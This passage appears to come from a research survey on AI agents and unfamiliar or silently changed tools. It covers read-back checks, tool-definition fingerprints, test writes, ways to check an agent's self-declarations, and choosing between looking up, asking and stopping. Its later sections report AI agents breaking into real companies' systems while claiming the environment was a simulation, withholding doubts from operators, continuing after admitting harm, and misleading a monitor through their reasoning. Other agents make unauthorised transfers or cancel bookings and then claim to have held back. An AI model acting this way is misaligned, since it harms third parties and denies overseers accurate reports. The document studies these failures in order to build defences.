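| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| New version number and an update notice | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 and 5.1 |
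| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 and 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored record after each write | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |

Announcing the update barely helped, although the notice gave its date and referred the agent to the documentation. Putting an instruction to search the documentation in the system prompt made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, perhaps because they had already read the documentation and saw no need to read it again. After the first task, agents could similarly stop following a standing instruction to declare unfamiliar tools. Placing the search instruction next to the request made every agent search, but this didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. When nothing had changed, the instruction also raised model calls from 2.9 to about 3.6 per task and input text by 40%.

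Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked well with both kinds of documentation. For example, an agent sets a task to priority 1, expecting that to be the highest, then opens the task and finds "Low", so it changes the priority to 4 and checks again. Agents that read back results used 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 for agents with valid experience. The higher counts include the calls needed to correct the error. The researchers did not test the instruction to read back results on unchanged tools, where an agent would only have to check once.

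The agent must also act on what it reads. Among untreated runs with current definitions in which the agent repeated the old usage, 94 of the 97 agents that read back the result succeeded, and 183 of the 184 that did not read it back failed. But when the service returned the stored record automatically, agents still failed 77 times, and in 59 of those runs they received a record showing the error and did not write again. Where the expected result is easy to specify, the harness can compare it with the stored record and return any mismatch to the agent as an error.

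Agents also copied the habit of checking. With outdated experience, they succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back step, 58% when the researchers left that step out, and 46% after the agent's own earlier task. Xu and colleagues present this as a warning about tests that use hand-written histories, but it also suggests that the scripts and notes an agent saves should include the check along with the call.

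### Fingerprints of tool definitions

The harness can detect many changes without involving the model. It stores a hash of each tool definition, which is a short string computed from the definition's text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The harness should put the arguments in a fixed order before computing the hash, so that reordering them does not count as a change.

At the start of each session, the harness fetches the tool definitions and compares each one's fingerprint with the one from the last session in which the agent used that tool successfully. If the fingerprints differ, the harness compares the two texts to find the changed part, treats the tool as unfamiliar, and marks every note or script based on the old version as stale. It can then write the declaration itself, stating, for example, that the definition of `calendar_create_event` now lists `guests`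 in place of `attendees` and that the agent's saved example uses the old field.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that hashes tools to detect a "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool after the user has approved it. The protocol also lets a server notify the harness when its tool list changes. Under McCaffrey's *TTL for List Results* (2026), each list comes with an estimate of how long it will stay current. The harness may fetch the list before then if a call fails unexpectedly, but a silent change never causes such a failure. Fetching the list at every session, and again after any notice, avoids relying on such failures.

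Marking notes as stale is not enough. In Experience Rot, labelling a memory file with the service version reduced the loss from outdated experience only from 27 to 20 percentage points. Adding the current documentation reduced it to 10. The content of the notes was still useful, since the agents' first writes contained the right details, such as participants, in 95% to 100% of runs. The harness should therefore keep the information about people and preferences, remove the old call, and put the current documentation next to the request.

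It can also check each call against the current definition before sending it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a validator that gives the model the specific error in a call and allows one repair. With several changes to the definitions at once, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one set of tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Simply asking the model again reached 72.7% and 61.0%. The repairs increased the amount of text processed by 33% and 47%, and some of the gain came from fixing errors the model also made before the definitions changed. A validator that rejects unlisted fields would have stopped the `attendees` call, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

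Fingerprints also produce alarms about trivial edits. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined a rule that requires new approval whenever any part of a tool's definition changes. The rule led to 2,004 approval requests for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to a description or title alone. Ignoring descriptions and titles would avoid those 807 requests, but a description can be the only part of a definition that explains what a number means. It is better to keep descriptions in the fingerprint and respond to such edits with a look-up instead of interrupting a person.

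### Changes that leave the definition identical

A fingerprint cannot reveal a change that leaves the text alone. Xu and colleagues' list of changes includes four of these.

| What changed | One version | Other version | Does the fingerprint differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Yes |
| Priority values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
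| Direction of priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday numbers | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month numbers | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Unit of duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

Even the first three go undetected if the definition refers the agent to the documentation instead of listing the fields. These differences are realistic. Interfaces to Todoist, a task manager, differ on whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, and Python and JavaScript start the week on different days.

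A second fingerprint, taken from the documentation page, would detect a change in meaning if the page explained it. *ETDI* (2025) proposes including a hash of the specification for the software behind the tool, which would reveal a change to the specification even if the tool's description stayed the same. Neither method works if every document still gives only "an integer from 1 to 4".

Version numbers can also miss changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls over several weeks and found seven tools whose responses had changed, although every recorded server version had stayed the same. The public registry of MCP servers does not help either, because it does not record versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). To catch these changes, the harness has to call the tool and check the results.

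### Test writes

In a test write, the harness makes a harmless change, reads the stored result with a separate tool and compares it with the result from an earlier session. For a task list, it would create a task with priority 1, open it and delete it. If the priority used to appear as "Highest" and now appears as "Low", the scale has been reversed. For a calendar, it would create an event with a duration of 60, which will end an hour after it starts if the unit is minutes and a minute after if the unit is seconds. If the harness puts an invented colleague's address in `attendees` and the calendar no longer recognises the field, the stored event will have no participants. The company would need to control that address, since the calendar may send it an invitation.

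Each of these tests works because the read tool shows the result in plain terms. If it returned only the number 1, the test would confirm that the service had stored a 1, but not whether 1 meant the highest or lowest priority. The test must also use a value that the change affects. Setting a review day to 2 shows whether 2 means Tuesday or Wednesday, but leaving the day at its default may reveal nothing.

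Search tools need a different test, because they store nothing to read back. *SilentProbe* compares the results of a search with and without a filter. On one service for finding people, a search with the company-size filter written as `51,200` returned 28,417 records. When the filter was written as `51-200`, the search returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no filter, so the service had ignored it. The comparison doesn't catch cases where the service applies a valid filter that does not match the request. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, models chose the documented value `used` in 23 of 23 calls and got plausible listings of the wrong kind.

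The harness should repeat these tests on a schedule as well as after a fingerprint changes, because the tests are most useful for catching changes that don't alter the fingerprint. A test still covers only the operations and values it uses, and the service can change again before the real call.

Checking the result of an irreversible action afterwards is too late to prevent damage, so an agent has to test the action on something disposable first. In the PocketOS case, an agent could have created an empty Railway volume, backed it up, deleted it through the API and looked for the backup. This test would have shown that the deletion took effect immediately and also removed the backup. The agent would still have had to look up which environment the real volume served.

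## Checking whether the agent's own statement can be believed

Profiles, probes, fingerprints and test writes do not rely on the agent's own account, but a rule that requires a declaration must rely on it at least partly. It therefore helps to assess the declaration as a court assesses testimony, by asking whether the witness was in a position to know what she describes, how soon she gave her account, how counsel phrased the questions, and whether independent evidence supports her answers. Researchers have examined similar questions about language models' statements, though mostly statements other than "I do not know this tool". They have tested whether models can predict their own success, describe their own conduct and recognise whether a system is real.

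### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate the probability that they would solve a task, and separately had them attempt it. This measures expected success, not familiarity, because a model may give a low estimate for a task that is hard even with tools it knows well. In the first experiment, the models estimated their chances on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved with capability.

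An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be far too high and still distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks, after estimating a 90% chance of success on each one it solves and 80% on each one it fails. Its average estimate is 85%, 35 points too high, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A harness that intervened only when the estimate was below 50% would catch none of the failures, while a threshold of 85% would catch all five. Choosing the threshold therefore requires comparing past estimates with outcomes. The same is likely to hold when an agent rates its familiarity with a tool.

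In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Half the jobs were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. All the models stayed overconfident even though they could see their earlier failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs, not because they got better at choosing them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed. An agent that wrongly rates itself as familiar with a tool may likewise make a sensible decision based on that mistake.

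In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 software repairs and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to tell successes from failures improved over the first few steps, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on repairs they would fail.

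Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before acting, and every model overestimated them. The gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Asking a separate instance

A harness can also send the question to a separate instance of the same model that doesn't have the working agent's history. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 difficult software repairs. Some instances judged the task beforehand, when they could read the code but not run it. Others judged the finished repair, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for faults.

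| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate afterwards, neutral prompt | AUROC before the work | AUROC afterwards, neutral prompt | AUROC afterwards, fault-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The early judges did slightly better than the neutral reviewers for all three models, although they had less information. With 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. One failed repair suggests how finished code can mislead a reviewer. The task involved a dark-mode setting in Chromium, the software underlying many web browsers. The early judge gave the repair a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the setting's exact name without a reference to consult, which is very close to a declaration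 of unfamiliarity. The neutral reviewer saw plausible code, judged its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance.

With the fault-finding prompt, reviewers rated 45% of failed repairs at 70% or higher, down from 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for failed and successful repairs alike, which a developer could achieve by subtracting a constant. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

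Fresh instances that read a run in progress usually lost confidence as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models gained confidence when judging their own work. But the fresh instances' estimates fell about equally for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. In both experiments, a late change in confidence was a poor predictor of success.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models

An accurate declaration should also be specific to the model that makes it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objects. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did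 not show where it was more likely to give in.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, with its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model's prediction from that same record | 0.28 |
| Its own prediction, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
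| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour better when they had more information, but the improvement did not come from knowledge specific to themselves. When they had the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. This 0.02 difference was not detectably larger for frontier models. Blandfort and Pawar attribute these results to models having learned a general picture of AI assistants, which they describe when asked about themselves.

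Most of these evaluations concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy. The one closest to a test of knowledge measured how well models answered questions in different subjects. Self-description from a summary had a correlation of 0.06 with performance. Other models' results correlated with it at 0.83, because the models mostly did poorly in the same subjects. Tools may be different, since two models from the same developer rarely invented the same package names in Churilov's experiment. If gaps in tool knowledge are that specific, an answer based on what assistants generally know will miss many of them, and another model's test results will help less than they did with academic subjects.

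Asking about the model itself also introduced a bias. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Agents could therefore overstate their familiarity with tools. One easy precaution is to ask how likely a capable AI agent would be to misjudge a command, since predictions about a generic agent were at least as accurate in these tests and less flattering.

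### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

The most detailed evidence on whether working agents recognise their environment is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models were therefore in an unfamiliar environment that their instructions described incorrectly, and each had to judge whether the description was accurate.

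In a run of almost 1,900 actions, Claude Mythos 5 generally called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of the same model, one at a time and without the history. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question in the rest. The gap was smaller for an internal research model. While it was actively testing whether the internet was real, it read 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 66% for separate instances.

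This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and that something about the run stopped it. It does not show how accurate the separate instances were, because 79% is only their recall. Suppose a harness shows them 100 outputs from real systems, of which they correctly call 79 real, and 100 from simulated ones. If they wrongly call five of the simulated outputs real, 79 of their 84 "real" verdicts are correct, or 94%. If they wrongly call 60 real, only 57% are correct. The comparison also favours the separate instances because they had to answer the question, while the working model could ignore it.

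Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model doing the task whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after it had committed to its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. It rose to about 40% after the harness replaced the history with a summary for the second time, though the first summary had no such effect. The decline can't have come from a lack of information, because the evidence that the internet was real had only accumulated.

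### The effects of wording and reminders

The answer also depended on how Anthropic asked. An open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different reply from a direct question about whether the model had access to the real internet. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then lowered this to 2% or less when challenged.

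Results for Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another of the incidents, show why it matters which property the question asks about. Asked whether its target was a real company, the model correctly answered yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it had authorisation, it also answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that it did not. This follow-up was leading, so its wording may explain some of those answers. But the model's actions also depended on authorisation. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it accessed the system (69% to 67%), whereas a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and most of that access was harmless reading.

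Reminders quickly lost their effect. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. The standing instruction in Experience Rot lost its effect in a similar way.

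### Accurate statements without a change of action

An agent can also describe its situation accurately and continue anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project during a test. The researchers replayed the run with simulated tools and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, the model said more often than not, with about four such facts added, that continuing would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued in every replay, even with 16 facts. Six of the seven models tested often continued in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

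This result also depends partly on wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between statement and action. The experiment also measured willingness to cause harm, which an agent may have even when it knows its environment perfectly. The experiment is still relevant to declarations because these models often did not act on their own answers.

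### False statements and honest mistakes

Suppose an agent says it knows that a storage volume serves only staging. It may be repeating an outdated page in good faith, which is an honest mistake. Or it may have contrary information, or some internal sign that it is guessing, and claim to know anyway, which is a false statement of familiarity. The agent's statement, the reasons it gives and the resulting tool call can be identical in both cases.

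An honest mistake and a false statement need different remedies. Current documentation should correct an honest mistake, but it may not help with a false statement, because the agent already had information that it did not report or act on. In one of Anthropic's replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted against its targets about as often as before. It stopped following its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. When documentation doesn't help, the developer has to change the model's training or take away the permission.

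Anthropic first treated Mythos 5's error as honest. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said the models had believed they were in a simulation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing. In July, Anthropic had also been encouraged that the research model stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

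Whether Mythos 5 misreported what it knew is still unclear. The higher rate of acknowledgement in private notes suggests it sometimes withheld doubts from operators, and its contradictory answers can't all have been honest reports. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences. In 19% of the actions where the model referred to a simulation, the translation indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can invent content, and Anthropic regards this result as only weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that the model was aware of being dishonest. Many training tasks do take place in simulations, which could have led the model to sincerely presume it was in one.

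Each of Anthropic's methods has a weakness that would also affect an investigation of a false declaration. A model's written reasoning omits some of what influences it, and its answers vary with the wording of the question. Replays start from a history that already contains bad decisions, so they may exaggerate how often a model continues making them. Other language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access for a separate review.

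A developer can at least avoid giving agents a reason to claim familiarity. If declaring unfamiliarity ends the task and training penalizes failed tasks, the agent has an incentive to stay silent. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where its assigned target disappeared, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay. Training can also discourage agents from speaking up. The released version of Mythos 5 was trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Its training also left out tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Anthropic thinks this omission contributed to its conduct, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

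### A procedure for checking a declaration

The evidence supports a five-step procedure, though it is stronger for some steps than for others. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, or tested any of the steps on declarations about unfamiliar tools.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the agent commits to a plan | Answers about real systems got worse during one long run; early estimates of success were slightly better | Statements about tools get worse in the same way |
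| Ask about named properties | Different questions drew different answers at the same point in a run | The right properties to name for each tool |
| Require the evidence | One follow-up question about authorisation made a model retract its claim | The same request exposes guesses about tools |
| Put the evidence to a fresh instance | Fresh instances recognised signs of a real system that two working models had missed | Fresh instances detect false beliefs about tools |
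| Compare with outside records | A separate model predicted conduct from records better than the model itself did | Records correct false declarations |

The best time to ask the agent is probably after it has looked around but before it changes anything. The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative a few steps into a task, and Kaddour and colleagues' early judges had read the code. An agent could therefore list its tools, read their definitions and inspect the files before answering. Because the effect of reminders fades so quickly, the harness should ask again immediately before an irreversible action.

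If the agent at PocketOS had been asked "Are you familiar with Railway?", it could have answered with general facts about a well-known company. It is better to ask about specific unknowns, such as whether the backups would survive the deletion. The agent should support each answer by citing documentation or the result of an earlier call. Ordinary software can confirm that the cited text exists, and an answer without a citation counts as a declaration of unfamiliarity.

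An agent can cite real evidence that doesn't support its claim. In the UK institute's replays, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Evidence supports a claim only if it would look different were the claim false. For example, a token that successfully reaches a storage volume doesn't show that the volume is only for staging, because the token could reach a production volume too.

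The fresh instance should receive the tool definition, the cited evidence and the question, but not the agent's plan or reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The fresh instance should also look for faults in the answer instead of trying to confirm it, and the developer should first test it on cases with known answers to measure how often it raises false alarms.

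Experience Rot gives some reason to expect this to work for tools that have changed, because a fresh instance has no outdated experience to copy. It would not help if the evidence gave only "an integer from 1 to 4", or if both instances had learned the same false fact in training. Using another company's model may not solve this. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, three models predicted whether each repair would work before it was made. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those.

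The last step is to compare the statement with records that the agent did not write, such as the results of tests without documentation, the fingerprints of tool definitions and the log of earlier calls. An agent may truthfully say that it has used a calendar successfully, even though its last logged success came before the tool's definition changed. The harness should treat a tool as unfamiliar if either the agent's statement or the records indicate unfamiliarity. Suppose declarations catch 60% of unfamiliar tools and record checks catch 70%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%. False alarms also add up, so rates of 5% and 10% on familiar tools become 14.5%. In practice the combined catch rate will probably be lower than 88%, because both checks can miss the same unannounced change.

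## Choosing between looking up, testing, asking and stopping

An agent that recognises a gap in its knowledge of a tool can look up the answer, run a harmless trial, ask a person or stop. The right choice depends mainly on where the missing fact can be found and how soon the agent needs it.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Documentation or a read-only query contains the answer | Whether deleting a Railway volume also deletes its backups |
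| Test | The documentation is silent or doubtful, and a trial can do no harm | Whether a task list treats priority 1 as the highest or the lowest |
| Ask | The answer depends on what someone wants or permits, or on something only they know | Whether an administrator blocked the package installer on purpose |
| Stop | Nothing can supply the answer in time, and a wrong guess would do serious harm | Deleting a volume when nobody available knows what it holds |

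A single action may need several of these. At PocketOS, a look-up would probably have shown what the deletion would affect, but only Crane could say whether he wanted anything deleted. He did not know that his token could delete volumes, so if asked about the token, he would have given a wrong answer. People are a good source on their own intentions and rules, but they often don't know how a tool behaves.

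Looking something up, testing it or asking about it is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change what the agent does next. For example, an agent that never sets priorities does not need to know whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. An agent can stop before its first irreversible step and leave everything as it was, but stopping halfway through changing a flight may leave the user with a cancelled booking and no new one.

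### Weighing the options

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, give a formula for comparing an agent's options:

utility = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

The cost covers the interaction an option requires, such as tool calls and questions. The weight λ sets how much that cost counts against a completed task, and η does the same for a critical error. In the experiments, a critical error meant that the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation, but the formula works for any serious harm.

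Suppose an agent has to clear out an old storage folder with an in-house command it has never used, and its developer has set λ to 0.2. All the figures below are invented.

| Option | Success | Cost | Critical error | Utility | Best when η is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 − 0.10η | Below 0.5 |
| Look up first | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.74 − 0.02η | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| Ask the owner | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.70 − 0.005η | 2.7 to 142 |
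| Stop | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | Above 142 |

Looking up is better than acting now when 0.74 − 0.02η > 0.78 − 0.10η. This holds when η exceeds 0.5, meaning that a critical error cancels out more than half a completed task. The look-up raises the chance of success by only two percentage points, so nearly all its value comes from the lower risk of a critical error. A developer who measured only completed tasks would see little reason to look things up.

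This calculation depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate for an agent unfamiliar with the tool. If the agent put the risk of acting now at 0.03 instead of 0.10, looking up would seem worthwhile only when η exceeded 4. For unfamiliar tools, the harness could replace the agent's estimate with a risk measured on other tools unfamiliar to the model.

### SURE-Act's measured gains

Liu, Jiao and colleagues used the formula to train SURE-Act, a small model that advises an agent at each turn whether to ask the user, search without changing anything, act reversibly or commit to something irreversible. Stopping is not one of its options, and it does not distinguish a trial from any other reversible action.

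Records of past runs contain only the outcome of the action the agent took. The researchers therefore copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each available kind of action for one turn in a separate copy, and then let the agent finish the task. They scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes with λ and η both set to 1.

SURE-Act raised the benchmark's overall score on 89 unseen task families by 0.058 for an agent running on Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. These gains are modest, and for the two smaller models the confidence interval across task families includes zero. Critical errors also became more frequent in every evaluation where they were reported, so the researchers describe the result as one about task competence, not safety.

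Much of the benefit may come from intervening rarely. SURE-Act permanently returns control to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. Without that rule, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the score on the development tasks fell by 0.071. Even with the rule, it did not clearly outperform a schedule that inserted one fixed kind of action about as often.

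SURE-Act was especially poor at choosing between looking something up and asking the user. The researchers tested this with 24 pairs of cases. In one case of each pair the missing fact was in the environment, and in the other only the user knew it, so the right response differed. SURE-Act ranked searching above asking every time, so it got none of the pairs right. On ordinary tasks, it chose to ask in 0.36% of decisions. The training data may explain part of this. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, which suggests one run per option was too few to learn from.

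The researchers compared many rules with the best single kind of action for each test set, chosen in hindsight. Always searching scored only 0.007 below that standard, while always asking scored 0.165 below it and always committing 0.210 below. SURE-Act scored 0.009 above it on the development tasks and had no advantage on new ones. These results support looking things up as the default response to a gap in knowledge, at least where searches use few resources and most answers are in the environment.

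### Knowing when not to act

An agent that rarely abstains can still score well on a test where few tasks require abstaining. To avoid this problem, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and abstain from the other, which differs in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. It passes only if it acts on the first and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

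The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The table gives the average for each of the eight reasons to abstain.

| Reason to abstain | When the agent can notice it | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing | Before using any tool | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | Before using any tool | 39% |
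| The instructions conflict | Before using any tool | 33% |
| The stakes are too high to proceed | Before using any tool | 36% |
| The available tools cannot do the job | Before using any tool | 67% |
| A critical tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| Sources of evidence conflict | During the task | 28% |
| A risk emerges | During the task | 55% |

The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act, but abstained correctly in only 59.1% of the cases where they should not. They were no more careful when a task would change something, abstaining correctly on 58.5% of such tasks compared with 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. In terms of the formula, the models did not behave as if an irreversible mistake had a higher η than a wrong answer.

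Some agents acted and then claimed to have held back. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500. This pattern occurred in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained. It is the most misleading failure in the experiment because the agent causes harm and then falsely assures the user that it did not act.

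Other failures were more common. In 19.7% of these runs, the agent went ahead without refusing. In another 17.8%, it rightly held back without explaining why, which prevented damage but left the user with nothing to act on. To stop usefully, an agent has to tell the user what it has already done, what it could not find out and who might know.

In 74% of the failures that began during a task, the agent had already seen the reason to abstain in a tool's output and continued anyway, so lack of information does not explain most of them. The order of steps also matters. An agent that had looked for a suitable new flight before cancelling the old one would have had little to undo.

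### Telling agents to quit

A short instruction can make some agents stop much more often. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios with banking, medical, smart-lock and other tools simulated by a language model. One version of the prompt only said that the agent could quit. Another listed four situations in which it had to quit. The fourth, which comes close to a rule about unfamiliarity, was having too little knowledge to judge whether an action might do harm.

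On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instruction raised average safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17.

| Model | Safety without the instruction | Safety with it | Helpfulness without it | Helpfulness with it | Runs in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 58% |
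| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because it had not been very helpful on them to begin with. The scenarios gave vague instructions, and the simulator was designed to make trouble likely. Unlike AgentAbstain, the test has no paired tasks in which the agent should go ahead, so the small average loss of helpfulness probably does not carry over to ordinary work. A developer who adopts such an instruction should also count how often the agent quits tasks it could have completed safely.

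The experiment also did not separate the four situations. A model may have quit because a request was vague, without considering whether it knew the tool.

### Training that increases invented tool calls

Training can work against such instructions. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that required a particular tool but withheld it. The correct response was to say that the tool was unavailable. The researchers counted how often a model instead made up a tool or its output, or misused an irrelevant tool.

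Researchers used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's use of tools. One version called tools directly, and the other had to reason before each call.

| Version | Invented calls, no tool offered | Invented or misused calls, only an irrelevant tool offered | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
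| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, trained to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training the original model to reason about school mathematics without tools also increased invented calls. Explicitly prohibiting such calls barely helped. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers helped much more, but it erased about half of the model's gains on real tool tasks.

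These results come from one small model, and they do not show that reasoning always makes agents less reliable. When no tool was offered, turning on reasoning mode in the newer Qwen3-32B raised its rate of invented calls only from 5.1% to 8.8%. In the AGNI experiment, more reasoning usually helped models adapt to changed environments. The more specific risk is that training rewards a model for successful calls but never for reporting that it cannot make one. A developer can check for this by withholding a necessary tool before and after training and comparing how often the model reports that it is missing.

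### Gaps that appear only during the work

Many requests look complete until the agent starts on them. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help in such cases. Each of its 150 software tasks and 150 database questions had three to five gaps. Some gaps were missing details, such as how short a stop has to be to count as a "quick pit stop", and others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agent could not find or guess the answers, but it could ask a simulated person, who supplied the missing fact if the question addressed a gap and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

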